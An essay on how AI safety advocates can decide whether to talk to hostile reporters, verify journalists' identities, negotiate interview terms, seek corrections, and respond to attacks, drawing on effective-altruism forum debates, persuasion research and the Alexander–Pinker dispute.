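We can't measure how much hostile coverage has slowed AI safety advocacy, because we can't observe how the movement would have fared if nobody had attacked it. Before-and-after comparisons are a poor substitute because critics attack when advocates are getting attention. In September 2026, for example, the attacks and the salience of AI both rose sharply, but Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown caused much of both, so the pattern doesn't show that the attacks made the public care more about AI.

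People can just as easily overestimate the effect of a hostile campaign when a bill fails after it. Opponents spend the most money on close contests, where some bills and candidates would have lost anyway.

A better method is to compare a group that was heavily exposed to an attack with one that was not. Trump aimed his posts mainly at his own supporters, so Democrats could serve as a rough comparison group. Between YouGov's July poll and AP-NORC's in late September, the share who thought AI was moving too fast rose by eight points among Democrats, from 68% to 76%, and fell by two among Republicans, from 56% to 54%. If the Republican share would also have risen by eight points without Trump's posts, then the posts lowered it by ten points.

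That estimate is unreliable. Two pollsters worded the question slightly differently, and YouGov's respondents could probably say they weren't sure. Democrats also heard what Trump said, and some may have become more worried because he told them not to be, which would make the effect on Republicans look larger than it was. The parties had also begun to diverge before September. Finally, the estimate covers only worry about AI, so it would miss Republicans who still think AI is dangerous but now believe that the people warning about it are traitors.

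It is unclear what coverage AI safety advocates would have received if nobody had attacked them. Conflict is one of the main reasons editors run stories about AI safety, so without the attacks, some of the space would have gone to friendlier articles about the advocates and some to other subjects.

Pollsters cannot go back and ask what people thought of the advocates on 7 September 2026. Future surges of criticism could be easier to judge, but only if pollsters start asking about trust in the advocates before the next one.

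## Should advocates speak to journalists they expect to be hostile?

Advocates have to decide whether to speak to a reporter without knowing how much harm an unfriendly article would do. The decision should depend mainly on whether the article would appear anyway and whether giving their side would make it less damaging. Effective altruists have argued about this for years, mostly on their own forums. Their evidence is mostly anecdotal and comes from charity work as well as AI.

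### Refusing by default

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, a reporter contacted a forum user called JKM, who asked other effective altruists how to handle such requests. One commenter's first rule was "don't talk to reporters", except those whose past work on subjects one knows well has been accurate and fair. The commenter sometimes offered to answer questions off the record, to find out whether a reporter wanted knowledge or just a quotation. Only one reporter, a Pulitzer Prize winner, had ever accepted. This test is harsh, because a reporter on deadline may sincerely want to learn and still need something to print.

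A month later, *Revisiting EA's media policy* (Arepo, 2022) criticised effective altruists for avoiding the press. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong replied that "don't talk to journalists" was a healthy norm, like advice not to smoke. He said almost everyone he knew who had given an interview about the community in the previous ten years had regretted it, because the journalists twisted their words and gave them no way to object. He made an exception for people willing to put a lot of effort into talking to journalists, and preferred to publish comments that reporters could quote.

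People can regret an interview that did no harm. A commenter called Elizabeth said that several effective altruists in Seattle gave long interviews for what they thought was an article about young philanthropists. The published article called young people awful for caring about poverty abroad instead of the opera. Elizabeth thought her quotation made her sound like an idiot, but two other commenters who knew the article disagreed, and thought it might even attract the right sort of person. Interviewees are probably poor judges of how ordinary readers will see their quotations.

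Habryka's sample may also be unrepresentative. Another commenter, Linch, recalled a survey of people involved in news events in which about 20% said the coverage was false in major ways, 60% found only minor errors and 20% found it accurate. Linch could not find the survey again, so the figures are uncertain. Habryka accepted that bad experiences might be the ones people talk about.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a different argument for keeping a low profile. Surveys suggested that only about 5% of effective altruists had joined because of the media, although most people who had heard of the movement had heard of it through the media. Todd guessed that with much less coverage the movement might keep 95% of its recruits but only 20% of its "haters". Arepo answered that people are bad at recognising what influenced them, and that advertisers willingly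 annoy most of their audience to reach the few who will buy.

Todd's argument suits a movement that wants a few committed members better than it suits a campaign for a law. A group like ControlAI needs legislators to believe that voters care, and most of those voters will never join anything. The group would lose a lot if those voters never heard of the problem, even if that meant few of them disliked the group.

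### Asking a press office first

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's local groups, tells members not to give unprepared interviews. It asks them to contact its media address first, so that staff can look up the reporter's earlier work, find out who else has received a request and hold a practice interview. It compares an interview to a talk in front of thousands of people, which few speakers would give without rehearsing. It also asks members to consider whether the article would be dropped if they declined, or would run anyway and be less informed.

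This is sensible advice for a student who runs a discussion group and has never spoken to a reporter. Its main weakness is that it is slow, and reporters often have to finish within a day or two. When CEA wrote the advice, it had no full-time media staff and said it could not act as a public relations firm for the whole movement. *EA will likely get more attention soon* also warned that CEA might miss coverage in student newspapers or in languages other than English.

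During the FTX scandal, CEA became more cautious and advised group organisers to "politely decline" interviews for a few weeks because it lacked the capacity to train them. *Media attention on EA (again)* added that any public comment about FTX could have legal implications. Refusing made sense even though the stories were certain to appear. A local organiser knew nothing about Bankman-Fried's accounts and was unlikely to make the coverage fairer.

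A shared press office has another disadvantage for AI safety advocates. A reporter investigating whether rich donors control the movement will be interested to learn that supposedly independent groups all forward their calls to the same address. PauseAI and ControlAI would do better to get media training separately and answer reporters themselves.

### Accepting nearly every request

In spring 2023, the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause brought AI risk onto television and into a White House press briefing. Some supporters urged advocates to accept any interview, even with antagonistic reporters, and to worry less about choosing their words. News stories usually fade within days, and these supporters thought keeping the subject in the news mattered more than avoiding mistakes. Their model was Pete Buttigieg, a small-city mayor who accepted almost every interview during the 2020 presidential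 primaries, became famous and later joined the cabinet. But Buttigieg is an exceptionally fluent speaker, and candidates who try the same approach and embarrass themselves tend to be forgotten.

Other advocates objected that journalists can easily portray outsiders as people to be ostracised. An interviewer can do this by asking a series of questions that push the guest to endorse the most extreme version of a view or to treat the AI companies as enemies. Resisting this takes concentration, so advocates have good reason to choose their words more carefully when a subject is in the news. The objectors also feared that AI risk would become a party-political issue, as climate change did.

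Advocates who are less bothered by bad press reply that a reporter can publish falsehoods about them whether or not they give an interview. They can then say publicly that the story is false, and the dispute may attract other reporters. This works best when the story contains a checkable error and the subject already has an audience. Both were true in Scott Alexander's case, but the New York Times still did not correct its sentence about Charles Murray. A public reply is much less useful against ridicule, because an article that makes someone look strange may contain nothing false.

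A more moderate approach is to speak to the reporter but agree on terms before saying anything important. AI reporters tend to like this idea. It makes their work easier, but they also know how that work is done. Most reporters who ask intrusive questions are not setting a trap. If advocates refuse to talk, reporters can get quotations from company spokespeople or accelerationists instead. Sometimes a single remark from a worried researcher is enough to connect a story about one chatbot to the larger risks. But the agreement works only if the reporter has a reputation to lose, so it would have been useless with "Michael Chen" of Acutus, who did not exist.

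The best evidence for talking to journalists comes from Sebastian Schwiecker, founder of the German charity adviser Effektiv Spenden. Schwiecker told Arepo of speaking to 20 to 30 journalists in three years without refusing anyone, and thought every resulting article or broadcast had done more good than harm. But most of this coverage was about giving to charity, in countries where few people had heard of effective altruism. Refusing everyone would have been a mistake for Schwiecker, but these interviews provide little evidence about reporters who are already hostile.

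### The reporter at the hotel

In 2018 The Economist wanted to write about the EA Hotel in Blackpool, an English seaside resort. The hotel let effective altruists stay free for up to two years while working on projects to improve the world. Arepo, who helped run it, remembers the reporter sounding excited about the idea. But Holly Morgan, who was running three retreats there, was close to exhaustion. The hotel was full, its owner was away, and she worried that publicity would attract freeloaders. She told the reporter he couldn't visit but could contact the owner.

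The journalist replied three days later that he was coming anyway. Morgan refused again, and the next morning the journalist wrote that he was already on his way and that "my editor definitely wants the piece this week". The residents turned him away at the door. The owner spoke to him, but only off the record.

The Economist's *Daytrippers and utilitarians* (2018) explained the hotel's purpose and its low costs fairly enough. Its last paragraph reported that none of the residents had been keen to talk, and ended with a neighbouring hotelier swearing about the noise from a recent party. Arepo thinks this took the place of a description of the residents' work. That is plausible, but the party had been noisy, and Morgan wrote cards to the neighbours to apologise. The hotelier's complaint is also funny, so a reporter who had spent a pleasant day inside might have used it too.

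Among commenters, Todd thought the mistake was encouraging the reporter in the first place, while Arepo saw the episode as a warning against avoiding the press. Arepo had at first blamed CEA's policy for the refusal but corrected this after Morgan explained that her advice came mostly from her own experience. Morgan wasn't sure whether she had made the right decision.

Her first refusal was reasonable given what she knew. Once the reporter had said that his editor wanted the piece that week, refusing could no longer prevent the article. It would probably have been better to offer him half an hour, perhaps in a café, with a rested resident who could explain the hotel's work. Soon afterwards a reporter from The Times arrived with a photographer and said the newspaper would run a story regardless. The owner let the reporter in to interview some of the residents. He thought the article could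 have been worse, though it contained errors he had tried to correct.

### The withdrawn invitation

The organisers of the 2025 event for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book withdrew Taylor Lorenz's invitation, a step further than declining an interview. She then published a newsletter calling the two men "grifters". *I Hate Journalism’s Culture Of Casual Calumny* described the newsletter as unfair but said the organisers were "basically asking for negative coverage".

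If the organisers had never invited her, she would have had no story about being excluded, and she might well have ignored the book, since she rarely covered the AI industry in detail. If she had attended, she might have attacked the book anyway, but she would have had to write about what its authors said. The organisers were also wrong to fear her, because a journalist who distrusts technology billionaires could have found something to like in a book that calls for AI companies to stop.

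Organisers can have good reasons to keep reporters out of an event. *Some post-EAG thoughts on journalists*, written after an effective altruism conference, gives the example of someone who is openly bisexual among friends at a party but does not want a national newspaper's fact-checker to confirm it. The post also admits that it is rather hypocritical to complain that critics misunderstand the movement and then complain when a journalist comes to learn about it. Organisers can avoid much of this conflict by telling everyone beforehand which reporters will attend and which parts of the event are private.

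People remember the hotel and the book event because unfriendly articles followed. When an advocate declines an interview and the reporter drops the story, people usually don't hear about it. The two cases therefore show how a refusal can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### A simple decision model

An advocate can compare the expected damage from talking with the expected damage from staying silent. Expected damage is the probability that the story runs multiplied by the damage it does if it runs. In the invented numbers below, a story does 10 units of damage without the advocate's side and 7 with it.

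| | Story likely to run anyway | Story that needs the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it runs if the advocate is silent | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance it runs if the advocate talks | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Expected damage from silence | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Expected damage from talking | 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 | 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 |
| Better choice | Talk | Decline |

The advocate should talk to the first reporter and decline to talk to the second, even though an interview would soften both articles equally. An interview with the second reporter makes the story three times as likely to appear, which outweighs the benefit of a softer article.

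With these damage figures, talking is better whenever the story has more than a 70% chance of running without the advocate. Even if the interview made publication certain, the expected damage would be 7, which is less than the expected damage from silence. If the story has only a 20% chance of running without the advocate, talking is better only if the chance of publication with the interview stays below about 29%.

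The figure of 7 is an average of good and bad interviews. Suppose a good interview cuts the damage to 5, but a bad one, in which the advocate says something foolish or the reporter twists a remark, raises it to 15. If one interview in five goes badly, the average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7. If two in five go badly, the average rises to 9. Even for the story that is likely to run anyway, the expected damage from talking is then 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, slightly more than from silence.

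An unprepared advocate may be right to refuse an interview that a colleague should accept. The decision depends just as much on the reporter. A reporter who is testing a serious accusation will often print a good answer, as Sharon Goldman did when she reported PauseAI's account of the firebombing suspect's messages. But one acting in bad faith may only want a sentence to distort, and then talking could easily do more damage than silence.

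### Where the numbers could come from

To estimate whether a story will run anyway, an advocate can start by asking the reporter CEA's question. If the reporter can name an editor, a date and several other interviewees, that is fairly good evidence that it will. But the reporter has an incentive to exaggerate, because people are more likely to talk if they think the article is inevitable. The advocate's importance to the story also matters. A newspaper can report on AI protests without interviewing any particular protester, but it will struggle to write a profile of someone who won't meet its reporter.

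Some writers attack advocates without interviewing them. Johnston describes long threads on X "exposing" people who had warned about AI in September 2026. Advocates could not have stopped these threads by staying silent, and probably could not have softened them by talking to the writers. Advocates would do better to talk to reporters who are deciding whether to repeat the accusations.

It is harder to find out how much an interview changes an article. Devin Kalish, another of Arepo's commenters, thought the worst articles about effective altruism generally contained no interviews with effective altruists. But a writer who has already decided to mock the movement may not bother to interview anyone, so articles with interviews may be better because fairer, more curious reporters wrote them, rather than because of the interviews.

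John Maxwell suggested, partly as a joke, that effective altruists should flip a coin to decide whether to accept each interview request. They could then compare how often accepted and refused requests led to articles, and how accurate and fair those articles were. Deciding at random would keep the friendlier reporters from all ending up in one group.

Few groups get enough requests to run a useful experiment. An experiment with the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference would need about 40 requests to distinguish a 20% chance of publication from a 60% chance, and about 400 to distinguish 80% from 90%. When CEA wrote its advice, it mentioned having heard from ten groups or individuals so far that year, so several organisations would have to pool their records. The smaller difference matters less, because with the invented damage figures, talking is the better choice for any story that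 is 80% likely to run.

A commenter called mako yass objected that the media would have changed by the time anyone had enough data. Maxwell replied that people can keep trying both policies and gradually shift towards the one that works better, without waiting for a final answer. They should flip the coin only when they are undecided, since nobody should leave a false accusation of violence unanswered for the sake of an experiment.

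The damage itself would be easier to test, with an experiment like the one suggested for the "Luddite" and "doomer" labels. Readers would see the same hostile article with the advocate's answer, with a line saying the advocate declined to comment, or with neither. The experiment would measure how much a good answer helps, but it could not predict whether a particular reporter would print it.

### What the model leaves out

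The model includes only the damage from a single story. In the example where declining was better, the difference was 2.2 units. A good chance of winning new supporters, or of explaining a bill to people who had never heard of it, could easily outweigh that. An obscure group might even benefit from a bad article, as new novelists did from bad reviews.

Refusing an interview can also affect later coverage. A reporter may be more likely to phone an advocate to check a later accusation if the advocate once gave him a straight answer than if the advocate turned him away. One of the hotel's representatives called the refusal a prisoner's dilemma in which "we defected". That is a little unfair to Morgan, who had no duty to receive an uninvited visitor, but reporters do remember how people treat them. But preparing for an interview takes time, and a small protest group may have better uses for a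 day than a conversation that ends up as one sentence in an article.

Finally, the person who decides whether to speak often doesn't bear the damage. Todd argued that because coverage affects the whole movement, people should avoid an interview if a significant number of others think it would go badly. That would protect PauseAI from a stranger's reckless remark, but it would also give the most nervous people a veto. Arepo worried more about what happens when everyone is cautious. Each refusal may be sensible for the person who makes it, but the reporter will still write the article, and will have only opponents and the least careful advocates to quote.

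## How can an advocate handle a hostile interview or article?

Advocates who decide to speak to a hostile reporter can do a lot to limit the damage, much of it before the interview. They can start by checking that the reporter exists.

### Checking who is asking

The email from "Michael Chen", the fake reporter from Acutus, contained a loaded headline and offered only a written interview. Johnston could find no such journalist and noticed the generic address, which was odd for an outlet that claimed to have many contributors. Together these details justified a closer look, though none of them proves much alone, since many real reporters email their questions and a young freelancer may have published very little.

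A more careful impostor would use a real journalist's name. In *I’ve been emailing obscure academics seeking radio interviews. Except I haven’t*, the Irish broadcaster Moncrieff (2026) described how someone used his identity to approach academics. In *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*, Cutts (2026) reported that someone posing as the British science writer Caroline Williams had sold a story to the news section of *Science*. The pitches were on subjects Williams covers, so an editor who looked up her name would have been reassured.

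Advocates therefore need to check the contact details as well as the name. They can look up the newsroom's phone number or the reporter's established social media account themselves and use it to ask whether the request is real. Editors have started making similar checks on freelancers. Looi (2026) wrote in *The age of impersonators and AI* that *Science* now reportedly insists on a video call with every journalist, and that Looi's own team plans to confirm identities through a second channel besides email. Video calls are not foolproof, because AI filters can change a caller's face.

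Advocates shouldn't open attachments until they have checked who sent them. *Chinese Hackers Impersonate Anthropic Employee to Extract AI Secrets* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that hackers posed as Anthropic researchers and former officials to approach AI policy experts at think tanks, universities and law firms. They invited some of them to join a fictitious advisory committee, exchanged a few friendly emails and then sent documents containing malware. These hackers didn't pose as reporters, but someone who did could just as naturally attach a list of interview questions.

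### Agreeing terms

Once the reporter's identity is clear, the advocate should ask what the story is about, when it will appear and who else the reporter has spoken to. If the article will contain an accusation, the advocate should ask for its exact wording and the deadline for a reply. "We're looking into your funding" is too vague to answer, but the advocate can check a claim like "We will report that a donor chose your policy positions" against emails and minutes.

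They should also agree on what the reporter may publish. The usual terms are:

| Term | What it usually allows |
|---|---|
| On the record | The reporter may quote the advocate by name. |
| On background | The reporter may use the information, and sometimes the exact words, with an agreed description such as "a former OpenAI researcher" in place of a name. |
| Off the record | The reporter may not publish what the advocate said, but may use it to look for other sources. |

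CEA warns that journalists and countries differ over what "off the record" means. An advocate is safer avoiding the jargon and agreeing with the reporter on what name or description will appear, and whether the reporter may quote or only paraphrase. The description needs care because, in a small field, it can identify an unnamed source. For example, "a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026" would lead most readers to Jacob Coxon.

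None of these terms guarantees that information will stay secret. A reporter who hears something off the record can ask other people about it and attribute the information to them. The agreement covers only publication, so an advocate who doesn't want the reporter to mention the conversation to anyone has to ask for that separately.

Conversations with reporters are on the record by default, and an advocate can't impose other terms afterwards. A reporter agrees not to publish something in order to hear it, and once they have heard it, that reason is gone. In October 2025 the American prosecutor Lindsey Halligan sent the journalist Anna Bower messages about a case and later said they were all off the record. Bower had never agreed to that, and published them. An advocate who lets something slip can still ask the reporter to leave it out, and a reporter who wants to stay on good terms may agree,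 but isn't obliged to.

### A call or a written answer?

Written answers suit precise accusations, especially those with legal consequences, because the advocate has time to check the facts and both sides have a record of the words. The reporter can still paraphrase an answer, print half of it, or write that the group declined an interview. One commenter on CEA's advice therefore overestimated the advocate's power in suggesting that emailing a single sentence would force the reporter to print it or drop the article.

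A call is better than email for clearing up a misunderstanding. If the reporter has confused PauseAI with Stop AI, an advocate may notice within a minute on the phone, but might never find out from a list of emailed questions. But people say careless things when they talk. A sensible compromise is to explain the context in a call on background, then send a short, on-the-record written statement about the accusation. Some publications won't cite the same person both by name and anonymously in one article, so the advocate should ask about this first.

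Another commenter recommended recording every interview. In California, where many AI safety groups have their offices, everyone on a confidential call has to consent to a recording. Advocates should tell the reporter even where the law doesn't require it, since a secret recording would make them look as if they were setting a trap.

### Answering during the interview

Denying an accusation can give a journalist a damaging quotation. A commenter on CEA's advice gave the example of "People sometimes think EA is a cult, but it's not", from which readers learn that somebody thinks it is. The commenter had seen that idea in the subheading of an otherwise favourable article. At many newspapers a sub-editor writes the headings, so a sympathetic reporter may not be able to prevent this. CEA's media adviser suggested starting with the true statement and not repeating the question.

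This is good advice about wording, but an advocate who never says a premise is false may seem to accept it. Suppose a reporter asks PauseAI why it sent a man to firebomb Sam Altman's home. PauseAI could answer, "We didn't. He posted 34 messages on our public chat server, and none explicitly called for violence. We condemn the attack." The first two words correct the premise without repeating it. The next sentence admits the connection the reporter already knows about, which makes the rest of the answer easier to believe.

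Media trainers often teach people to acknowledge a question briefly and then move to the point they came to make. This can work in a three-minute television interview about a bill, but it is a bad way to handle a question about violence or money, because the audience will notice the change of subject. If the advocate can't discuss something, such as a former employee, it is better to say so. Reporters sometimes phrase a guess as if it were confirmed, or repeat a question ten minutes later, and a plain refusal protects against both.

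Advocates should also avoid guessing at the reporter's motives, because they rarely have evidence for such a guess. A remark like "you're only asking because the industry wants you to" would also probably draw more attention than anything else they said in the interview. If there is evidence of a conflict of interest, they can present it and let readers judge the motive.

### A question about billionaires

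Imagine a small group that campaigns for mandatory testing of powerful AI models and gets 70% of its money from Coefficient Giving. A reporter asks its director: "Billionaires pay for your campaign. Why should anyone think you're more than their front?"

A poor answer would be: "We are not a front for billionaires. That's a smear spread by the AI companies, and thousands of scientists agree with us." The reporter could use the first sentence as a headline. The second accuses AI companies of spreading a smear, and the director probably can't prove that this reporter got the claim from them. The claim about thousands of scientists is too vague to check, and the reader still doesn't know who funds the group.

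A better answer would be: "About 70% of our money comes from Coefficient Giving, whose best-known donor is Dustin Moskovitz. The full list of our funders is on our website. Our funding is a good reason to check our work. We want companies to test their most powerful models before release, and we've published our reasons."

This is less exciting, but it answers the question and gives the reporter facts to check. It also concedes that funding matters. Johnston made a similar concession about well-funded groups, including those that warn about AI, before examining the money behind their critics. This makes his article more persuasive because readers can see that he applies the same standard to both sides.

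The director could have mentioned the main donor before the reporter asked. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) found that damaging information did less harm with mock jurors when the side it hurt disclosed it first. A newspaper interview differs from a trial because the reporter may print the damaging fact and leave out that the director volunteered it. But an advocacy group's funding is usually easy to find, so waiting gains little.

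A good reporter would then ask whether the director would still have the job if the group decided that AI was safe. The answer is probably no. The director could add that many people without such a job are worried too. Alexander (2026) made this point in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, in response to the related charge that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products. Alexander cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

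The survey is decent evidence that the worry extends well beyond the companies and campaign groups. It doesn't rule out that some companies exploit the worry, so Alexander goes too far in calling all the stories about corporate motives "clearly false". The survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has received grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. A director who cites it to prove independence from that donor should mention the grants before the reporter does.

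### Asking for a correction

After publication, the advocate should separate errors of fact from judgements. A wrong grant amount, a misattributed quotation or a claim that someone still works for a group they left is an error of fact, which the advocate can settle with documents. Calling PauseAI "anti-AI" or interviewing two critics and one supporter is a judgement, which an editor may defend even if it is unfair.

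An advocate asking for a correction should quote the incorrect sentence, give the right information, attach the evidence and suggest new wording. The request should go to the reporter and an editor, or only to an editor if the problem is the headline. It is best to leave out complaints about tone, because an editor who would fix a wrong figure may become defensive after reading two paragraphs about the newspaper's bias.

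A sentence can mislead without containing a false word, as the New York Times's sentence about Scott Alexander and Charles Murray did. The person written about can then ask for a clarification. The Times could have added that Alexander's post agreed with Murray about poverty and retraining, not about race. An editor could add that without admitting to a hostile purpose, although newspapers generally dislike changing a story after publication.

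If the newspaper refuses to make a correction, the next step depends on the country. Most of Britain's big national newspapers belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation, whose code requires them to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. Complainants normally have four months from publication to complain. The code also allows newspapers to take sides, so it is little help against ridicule. The Guardian is not a member and has its own readers' editor.

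The United States has no equivalent national regulator. From 2003 to 2017, The New York Times had a public editor who investigated readers' complaints, but the role ended four years before the paper's article about Alexander. An anonymous site like Acutus has no named editor to write to. An American advocate may therefore have to publish a reply.

A published reply should link to the article's exact claim and to the evidence against it. If an interview quotation misled readers, a recording or transcript is better than an angry description. Whoever publishes it must include the embarrassing parts and should say how much it was edited. *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex* discloses that Davis edited the transcript significantly for clarity. That is reasonable for a conversation full of interruptions, but in a dispute over exact words the advocate should also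 release the recording.

### Does answering an attack work?

*Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reports the best-known experiments on this question, six in all, with a total of 1,773 participants. Participants encountered a speaker who rejected the scientific evidence, mostly on vaccination but also on climate change. In some versions nobody replied. In others an advocate for science answered with facts about the subject, exposed the speaker's misleading technique, or did both.

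Someone might claim, for example, that people should refuse a vaccine unless it is completely safe. An advocate could reply with facts by describing the vaccine's safety record, or address the technique by pointing out that no medicine is completely safe, so the speaker is demanding the impossible.

People's attitudes towards vaccination and their intention to get vaccinated suffered most when nobody replied. Either kind of reply reduced the damage, and Schmid and Betsch found no evidence that combining them worked better. They also did not find that replies backfired, even among groups who might be especially resistant, such as American conservatives. But a reply did not generally undo all the harm, so an advocate who could get a misleading debate cancelled by refusing to take part might do better to refuse.

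The results apply best when a hostile article makes a false claim that documents can disprove. For example, opponents of SB 1047 claimed that it would jail AI developers for mistakes. An advocate could have replied with the fact that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, or with a point about technique, that opponents were leaving out the word "knowingly". The results apply less well to whether AI will kill everyone, because informed people disagree widely about extinction, while scientists have overwhelming evidence about common vaccines. An advocate who treats every sceptic as a science denier would be assuming the point in dispute.

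The speakers in these experiments also attacked a scientific position, not the advocate's honesty. Exposing a technique is different from attacking a person. Readers can check a claim like "This chart leaves out the last five years," whereas "they're hiding the truth" is a guess about motive.

### Can advocates answer before the attack?

In psychology, inoculation, or "prebunking", means warning people about a misleading argument before they meet it. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), by van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, reports an influential early experiment with 2,167 Americans. Telling participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming raised their estimates of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. Showing them a misleading petition then wiped out almost all of that gain. Participants kept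 about 6.5 points of it when the researchers first gave a general warning about such tactics, and about 13 when the researchers first explained in detail what was wrong with the petition.

Later results are less encouraging. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues, 2024) tested six kinds of advance message on 6,816 people. One tried to strengthen trust in climate scientists, which is fairly close to what an advocate expecting a personal attack would need. Disinformation reduced belief in climate change by 0.16 standard deviations and made feelings about climate action more negative by 0.33. The advance messages gave almost no protection, with all effects below 0.2 standard deviations. These messages were mostly general, whereas the more successful warning in 2017 rebutted the specific petition that people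 were about to see.

The timing of a correction also affects how well it works. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues showed 2,683 people true and false news headlines, and told them whether each was "true" or "false" before, while or after they read it. A week later, labels shown afterwards had reduced mistakes about which headlines were true by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for labels shown with the headline and 5.7% for labels shown beforehand.

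It makes more sense for an advocate to prepare accurate answers to likely accusations and publish routine documents, such as a donor list and a policy on violence, than to spend much effort on general warnings to the public that critics will lie. Reporters can then consult this material before they write, and the advocate can respond quickly after publication. A detailed warning may still be worthwhile for a donor or legislator's office that is about to receive a specific false claim.

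### When a reply spreads the attack

The fear that corrections make people believe a myth more strongly is probably exaggerated. The commenter on CEA's post who warned against repeating the word "cult" cited an earlier paper saying that corrections can backfire. Ullrich Ecker, who co-wrote that paper, later tested the idea with Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020). In three experiments with 1,718 participants, people who had read a correction of a claim that was new to them generally did not believe the claim more after a week than people who had never heard of it.

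This is reassuring about false claims that have a clear correction, but less so about embarrassing facts or ridicule. If an article makes an advocate look odd, a reply may introduce thousands of people to the behaviour without giving them a reason to think better of it.

Whether a reply is worthwhile depends partly on how many of the people it reaches have already seen the attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack lowers a reader's trust in an advocate by 10 points and a good reply restores 6. The reply then raises trust by 6 points among people who had already seen the attack, but people who learn of the attack from the reply end up 4 points lower. Replying does more good than harm if more than 40% of the people it reaches had already seen the attack, though a reply that also wins sympathy would do better. A press release is therefore a poor answer to a post that 300 people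 read, because most of the people it reaches won't have seen the post. A private email to a worried donor may be a good one.

Scott Alexander's quarrel with the New York Times shows how much attention a reply can attract. In June 2020 he replaced his blog with a protest about his real name, which 513,000 people read, according to his *Statement on New York Times Article*. Quillette's *Scott Alexander Philosopher King of the Weird People* (2021) noted that searches for the blog rose sharply and that the New Yorker in effect covered the story before the Times did. Many people who had never heard of the blog thus learned that its author wanted to keep his real name private.

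But the protest also won Alexander prominent supporters, including the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. The Times article did not appear until February 2021, after Alexander had published the name himself. Without the protest, the newspaper might have printed it the previous summer. The protest was a reasonable risk for someone with a large and loyal audience, but an unknown campaigner could easily have got the unwanted attention without the supporters.

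### Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker

Six years later, Alexander and Pinker disagreed about AI. Pinker, who had expressed doubts about AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, posted about the subject on social media in September 2026. On 20 September, Alexander challenged him to a public debate, saying Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". In another post, Alexander accused him of making or sharing dirty attacks, such as suggestions that people fear AI only because they are male or that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy.

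In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate, arguing that formal debates reward clever put-downs and reduce complicated subjects to two sides. He apologised for any inadvertent offence, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and said he had never publicly criticised Alexander or called him names. He still thought most of the "doomer scenarios" were preposterous, but he distinguished attacking an idea from attacking a person.

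On 6 October, Alexander (2026) answered with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, in which he called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He promised to address Pinker's arguments before "directly impugning your honor". He admitted that he had not proposed the debate to find the truth, and that he would have enjoyed reading Pinker's words aloud and asking "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. Much of this is a joke, including a remark that Californian law prevents him from proposing a duel, but the accusation of dishonor is serious.

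The letter's argument is much better than its insults. Pinker had objected that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that the argument for danger needs only the common-sense claim that later AI models are more intelligent than earlier ones and will eventually surpass people. He pointed out that Pinker had doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome failures such as GPT-3's inability to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that sum, and by 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

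This is a strong reply to Pinker's forecasts, and readers can check it, but it answers his point about experiments less well. A system might be far cleverer than any scientist and still have to wait weeks for a laboratory result, which could slow it down without making it safe. Alexander's comments about honour don't strengthen his case.

Pinker's conduct was still a fair subject. People are entitled to object if a famous professor shares posts that mock their sex or lifestyle instead of answering their arguments. Pinker's denial leaves part of the accusation unanswered, because Alexander was complaining about the treatment of a whole group and posts Pinker had shared, not only about insults to himself. But dated examples of the posts would support that complaint better than the word "dishonorable". Alexander could have published them separately, so that a quarrel about manners did not distract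 readers from the argument about intelligence.

Pinker has some reason to feel that he received a personal attack in return for a polite letter. He is also right that "preposterous" describes a scenario and not a person. But the distinction is less clear in practice than he suggests, because readers who are told that an idea is preposterous will probably think less of the people who have devoted their careers to it.

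Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, replied at great length on 23 November and used Alexander's taunt, "Really? Really?", as his first heading. He followed it with a quotation from "AI 2027", a forecast Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI releases biological weapons and sends drones to kill the survivors. Pinker might have quoted the scenario anyway, but Alexander's mocking question gave him a memorable way to introduce it.

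No poll measured how readers judged the exchange. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026), an outsider, wrote a satirical verdict in the novelist's voice that gave Pinker a narrow win. The score means little, but Robbins also made the useful observation that both men think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it but not ban it, yet the public sees only "a frightened man and a calm man" and can hardly tell what they disagree about. Many AI safety advocates want regulation, and Pinker, a well-known sceptic, apparently supported some. An open letter that began by asking him which rules he would accept might have produced a public answer that advocates could show to legislators.

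## How should an advocate answer being called a Luddite?

"Luddite" is harder to answer than a wrong grant figure because no document can disprove it. People who use the word are usually guessing that an advocate wants rules for AI because they dislike or fear machines. Advocates can ignore the word, deny it, correct the history behind it, accept it with pride, or go straight to the danger and the rule they want. The last is probably the best default, but nobody seems to have compared the five answers in an experiment. The evidence comes from research on other insults and from people who have tried some of these answers.

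### Ignoring it

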